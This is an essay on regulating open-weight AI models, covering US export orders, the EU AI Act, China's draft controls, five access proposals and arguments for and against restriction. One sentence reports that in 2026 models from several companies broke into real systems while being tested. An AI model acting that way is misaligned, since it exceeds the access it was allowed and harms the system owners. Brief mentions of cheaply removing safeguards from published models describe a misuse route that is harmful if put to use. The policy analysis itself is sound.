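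A single letter therefore ended access to a hosted model for hundreds of millions of people in one evening. Kimi K2.7 could also do what had alarmed the government, but it comes from a family of models whose weights Moonshot publishes, and a letter could not have withdrawn the copies that people already had.

The legal basis for the order is also uncertain. The Harvard Law Review published an essay on whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. Export controls normally apply to things that move from one country to another, but Tech Policy Press notes that a hosted model's weights stay in the United States and only access crosses the border.

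US export rules have mostly not covered published model weights, even though these cross borders. A January 2025 rule covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. It excluded open-weight models, according to the law firm King & Spalding, and the government dropped it that May. The usual reason for the exclusion is that nobody can contain a file that anyone in the world can download. Oddly, the exclusion means stricter controls on models that providers can monitor than on models that nobody can.

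In September 2026, the lawyer Khawam argued in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but "only at the right chokepoints". The most plausible chokepoint is the equipment needed to run the largest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro is so large that most people who want to use an altered version would have to rent computers. A government could require the companies that rent them out to refuse certain customers, but it could do little about a small model on a laptop. This control may also stop working for larger models in time, because running a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a more than 280-fold fall in the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 between late 2022 and late 2024.

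The government has also relied on requests. Lawfare's October analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order of 2 June disclaims any licensing requirement, but a company that has just seen a rival lose two models overnight may not feel free to refuse such a request. A licensing law would at least specify what developers had to prove.

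Such a law could face a constitutional challenge if courts decided that weights are a form of speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers that question open and recommends building speech protections into any licensing system from the start.

### The European Union: the strongest open models lose their exemption

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers normally have to write technical documentation for regulators and the businesses that build on their models. A developer that publishes a model's weights and design under a free and open licence doesn't have to write this documentation, but it must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

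Models with "systemic risk", meaning those powerful enough to cause large-scale harm, lose the exemption. This is because publishing a model lets others inspect it, which can replace some paperwork, but does not make a dangerous model safe. According to Tse and colleagues, the code of practice that accompanies the Act requires developers of such open models to evaluate them, test them against deliberate misuse, report serious incidents and protect them against theft and attack.

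The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. By a common rule of thumb, the number of calculations is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 400 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ calculations and exceed the threshold, while one with 70 billion weights trained on the same data would need about 6.3 × 10²⁴ and stay below it. As training methods improve, smaller models can become as capable as older, larger ones, so a fixed threshold gradually becomes a worse measure of danger.

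The rules also leave a gap after publication. Someone who modifies a model takes over the developer's duties only if the change is large, and the European Commission's guidelines set the threshold at about a third of the computing power used for the original training. Fine-tuning the 400-billion-weight model on a million tokens would take roughly one 15-millionth of the original computing power. *The Open-Weight Paradox* calls this a regulatory blind spot, because removing the safeguards takes so little computing power. The gap covers hobbyists who publish altered models openly and companies that accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, as well as criminals, who would ignore the duties anyway. Other rules may still apply to a product that a company builds on the model.

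Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the EU market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Restricting a hosted model's market access can end most of its use in the EU. If a model's weights have been published, the Commission can punish the developer and stop further official distribution, but Europeans who already have the file can keep using it. A foreign developer that gives its model away and earns nothing in Europe also has less reason to fear a fine.

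The EU can therefore influence open-weight models mainly before they are published. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, notes that the code of practice takes account of this by encouraging developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards before release and on clear warnings to people who build on their models.

### China: draft export controls with easier terms for open source

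On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft covers installing a restricted model abroad, but it doesn't cover giving foreigners access to the model through a website, app or programming interface. In June the US Commerce Department treated that kind of access as an export.

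The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, and it simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The weights of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 would presumably stay available, but a future model's weights might need a licence. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk explained in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

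This draft could affect misuse more than any American or European rule, because the strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies. Chinese officials could ask for evidence about a model's hacking ability before its weights leave the country. But a simplified licence may require little more than filling in a form, and China's government has commercial and strategic reasons to control exports as well as preventing misuse. It might hold back a fairly harmless model to protect an advantage, or approve a dangerous one because it wants the world to build on Chinese technology.

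### Five proposals and the routes they block

Governments and researchers have proposed several further controls on access. Each can block only some of the four ways a safe release can lead to unsafe AI: people can remove the safeguards, copy the model's abilities from its answers, rebuild it from a published method, or use it as it is.

| Proposal | Routes it can block | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
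| Release tiers based on ability | Removing safeguards, for models above the limit | Every developer with a comparable model |
| Delay while defenders prepare | None for good, but it postpones removal and direct use | Comparable developers, and the people who fix the weaknesses |
| Identity checks for risky uses | Direct use and copying | Every provider of a comparable hosted model |
| Duties on sites that host altered models | The spread of models whose safeguards someone has removed | Download sites in every country |
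| Controls on computing power | Rebuilding and large-scale copying | Chip makers, data centres and their governments |

#### Release tiers

Özcan and colleagues want developers to demonstrate that a model is safe before releasing it openly. Most models could still be free to download. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but was valuable to science, its developer might let only verified researchers download the weights, much as UK Biobank gives approved researchers access to medical data. Others could use the model in a closed environment without getting the weights. Some models might never be safe enough for any of these options. Özcan and colleagues want government safety institutes to develop the thresholds, with help from specialists in fields such as biology.

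Tse and colleagues propose sorting models into three zones. A green model can go straight to full release, a yellow one needs restricted or staged release, and a red one is not released. The zone depends on the model's abilities, who might misuse it, where people will run it, and how well society could cope with the harm. A model could therefore move from yellow to green if, for example, hospitals improved their defences. DeepSeek's tiers instead depend mainly on how a model compares with its rivals.

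The paper, co-written by Z.ai staff, presents GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, though its restricted stage lasted only two weeks. A restricted stage that ends in full publication on a fixed date gives defenders some time, but attackers can still get the weights afterward unless the developer is willing to call off publication.

Limiting downloads to verified researchers leaves the risk that one of them will leak the weights. If 1,000 researchers each had a one-in-1,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Meta's first LLaMA model leaked about a week after its release to researchers. Letting researchers run experiments on the developer's computers avoids this risk, but it rules out some research and gives the developer control over the rest.

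One developer outside the system can make the tiers pointless for a given ability. Özcan and colleagues describe how Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because the model might help people make weapons. DeepSeek then published an updated R1 that scored higher on a general index. General scores are weak evidence of whether a model can help make weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but no common standard required DeepSeek to find out.

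#### Delay while defenders prepare

The 30-day period in the US executive order and Anthropic's Project Glasswing are both versions of this idea. The value of a delay depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose a new model finds 1,000 serious flaws on its first day, and programmers can fix 20 a day. After 30 days, 400 flaws remain. If a rival publishes a similar model on day 10, attackers can use it to look for the 800 that remain then. But if programmers could fix 40 a day, they would finish in 25 days, before the delay ended.

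Adding people to repair software can therefore help as much as a longer delay, and unlike a delay, it does not depend on what rivals do. The June executive order also required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with industry to check reported flaws, decide which are most urgent and distribute fixes. The clearinghouse addresses the shortage of repairs that slowed Glasswing, but neither it nor a month's delay would do much about a danger with no quick repair, such as AI help with biological weapons.

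#### Identity checks

A provider can let anyone use a model to write letters or ordinary programs, but ask for proof of identity when someone wants help with attacks on software or work on dangerous viruses. OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for security professionals are based on this idea. Identity checks make misuse riskier for the user and the model harder to copy, but criminals can steal a verified customer's account or buy access from a reseller.

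Customers can also go elsewhere. Anthropic says Z.ai did so when Fable's safeguards got in its way. One provider with lax checks can undo the efforts of the rest, so legally requiring checks from all providers would work better than voluntary programmes, though the requirement would still not apply to providers in other countries.

With open-weight models, there is no provider to do the checking. Tse and colleagues suggest that download sites and the businesses that run the models do it instead. Just Security published an objection to requiring such checks through export controls, which would force developers to identify everyone who downloads a model. The objection is that this would end open access as people know it and do little about misuse by people inside the exporting country. The first point is strongest for ordinary models, because whether to allow free, anonymous access to a model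 that can break into company networks is the question in dispute.

#### Duties on download sites

Hugging Face already removes some models made for attacks, but not consistently. A law could require large sites to act on such models, identify people who upload many altered models, and keep an original model's restrictions attached to its copies. Tse and colleagues report that these restrictions often disappear when someone uploads a modified version.

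Hugging Face held more than two million public models in 2025, so most checks would have to be automatic. Özcan and colleagues mention a commercial scanner that has already found security weaknesses in thousands of the site's models. Checking fairly for missing refusals would be harder. A site could send each model a standard set of harmful requests, but base models that never had refusals would fail along with models altered for crime. The site would therefore also have to consider how uploaders describe and promote their models.

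These duties would mainly hinder people who can download an altered model but cannot make one. A single site in a country without such a law could host everything the others removed, and people can share files without any site. But each extra step deters some users, and careless companies are especially likely to take whatever the best-known site offers.

#### Controls on computing power

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can design or make them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes building checks into the chips, starting with three rules. Chips would keep a signed record of large training runs, the most capable models would run only on approved machines, and the hardware would have to confirm regularly that it was following the rules. A chip that missed a confirmation would lose some of its functions. Machines without an internet connection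 could use a licence that expires unless renewed.

This proposal is the only one of the five that could stop a group from rebuilding a model whose design is public. Limits on chips already threaten to slow Moonshot and Z.ai. But the proposal would do almost nothing to stop people from removing safeguards, because that takes too little computing power to appear in any record of large training runs.

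Chips without the new checks would also remain in use for years, and smuggling is already a problem. US prosecutors uncovered a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. A country with its own chip industry, most obviously China, could refuse to take part. China has about 15% of the performance of the world's large AI computing clusters, compared with about three-quarters for the United States, but that 15% is enough to train today's leading open-weight models.

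### The case against restriction

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, argued that restricting access to powerful models could create a worse danger than misuse. He compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can build any of them to be useful for everything except harm. To guarantee safety, he argued, a government would have to keep the model itself away from almost everyone and offer the public only a limited service.

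The people with full access would then have a large and growing advantage. They could retrain the model, study it and use it to build the next one, while everyone else could only send it questions. Others who wanted the same power could pay to train their own model, steal one, or work their way into the company or agency that controlled it. A licensing board would decide who could build the most powerful technology in the world, and established companies would have a strong incentive to influence its decisions. If AI is as powerful as the supporters of restriction fear, Howard's argument becomes stronger, because the few with full access gain more.

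*The Open-Weight Paradox* considers how access rules in some countries affect others. Only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. A ministry in one of the other countries can run a small open-weight model on its own servers or send its data abroad. If rich countries restricted open weights, the ministry would lose the option of running a model itself.

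Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 in June, two months after that paper appeared, is better evidence for the paper's concern than anything in it. Customers worldwide lost the model because of one government's decision, with no warning or chance to object. A hospital in Brazil that had downloaded an open-weight model would have been able to keep using it.

The paper also argues that restriction shifts risk rather than removing it, because people who cannot get a model legally may turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers or unmonitored tools. It cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned. This shows that people get around bans, but not that the bans left those organisations worse off. Employees' secret use of chatbots is also weak evidence of what criminals would do if they could not get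 a strong hacking model. According to the paper, far fewer people would turn to these other sources if governments offered monitored and affordable alternatives, so its argument is mainly against restriction without such alternatives.

An August 2026 article in Just Security warned that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would lead the rest of the world to build on Chinese models.

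Howard would rather regulate how people use AI than how companies develop it. Whoever causes harm would be liable, and anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it and sometimes pass an inspection. These rules would influence many careless companies, which have property to lose and want to stay in business, but they would do little to deter an anonymous gang abroad or a terrorist who expects to die.

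Later events have also undermined Howard's claim that developing a model cannot be harmful in itself. In 2026, models from several leading companies broke into real systems while their developers were testing them. Developers now have to let a model act in order to train and test it, so a rule that applies only once customers use the finished product starts too late, even if testing is a form of use, as Howard could reply.

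### The 2023 answer, and what has changed since

Two months after Howard's essay, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI published the best-known case for restraint, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They accepted that open release had been good for most software and most AI models, but expected some future models to be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They wanted developers to assess the risk before each release.

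They also argued that many of the goals people have for openness can be met without publishing weights. Outside researchers can study a model through special access, independent auditors can test it, and a company can share its profits or give the public a say in its decisions. Publishing weights also does not automatically spread power, because someone who downloads a model still lacks the chips to train the next one and has no influence over the company that will. The figures on computing power in *The Open-Weight Paradox* support this point, although that paper uses them to argue for openness.

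Parts of this answer have become stronger since 2023, when a model too dangerous to publish was only a prediction. K3.1 Pro, which is available to anyone, has now matched a model that Anthropic offers only under tight restrictions. Training a leading model now also costs much more than the roughly $100 million Howard assumed, so open weights give the public a copy of what a few companies have built but do not let many others compete with them.

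Other parts of the argument have become weaker. It works best when the few companies that can build the strongest models are also willing to withhold them. Today several Chinese companies publish models within months of the leaders, so an American developer's restraint usually delays public access instead of preventing it. The alternatives to publishing weights have also reached far fewer people than open release has. Glasswing admitted only selected organisations, and the withdrawal of Mythos 5 in June showed that even they could lose access overnight.

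These changes favour narrow restrictions. Most open-weight models add little to what is already public, so the case for withholding weights is much stronger when a model would clearly exceed every public model at something dangerous. For the models in between, Tech Policy Press published a reasonable proposal not to ban open models, foreign or domestic, but to require their developers to reduce foreseeable risks, just as developers of closed models should.

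People who depend on hosted models also need some protection from the companies and governments that control those models. The transparent legal process that Anthropic demands would help its American customers more than its foreign ones, who cannot vote for American legislators. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes giving foreigners a voice through an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Bengio's coalition of governments has a similar purpose. Either would struggle unless the United States and China joined.
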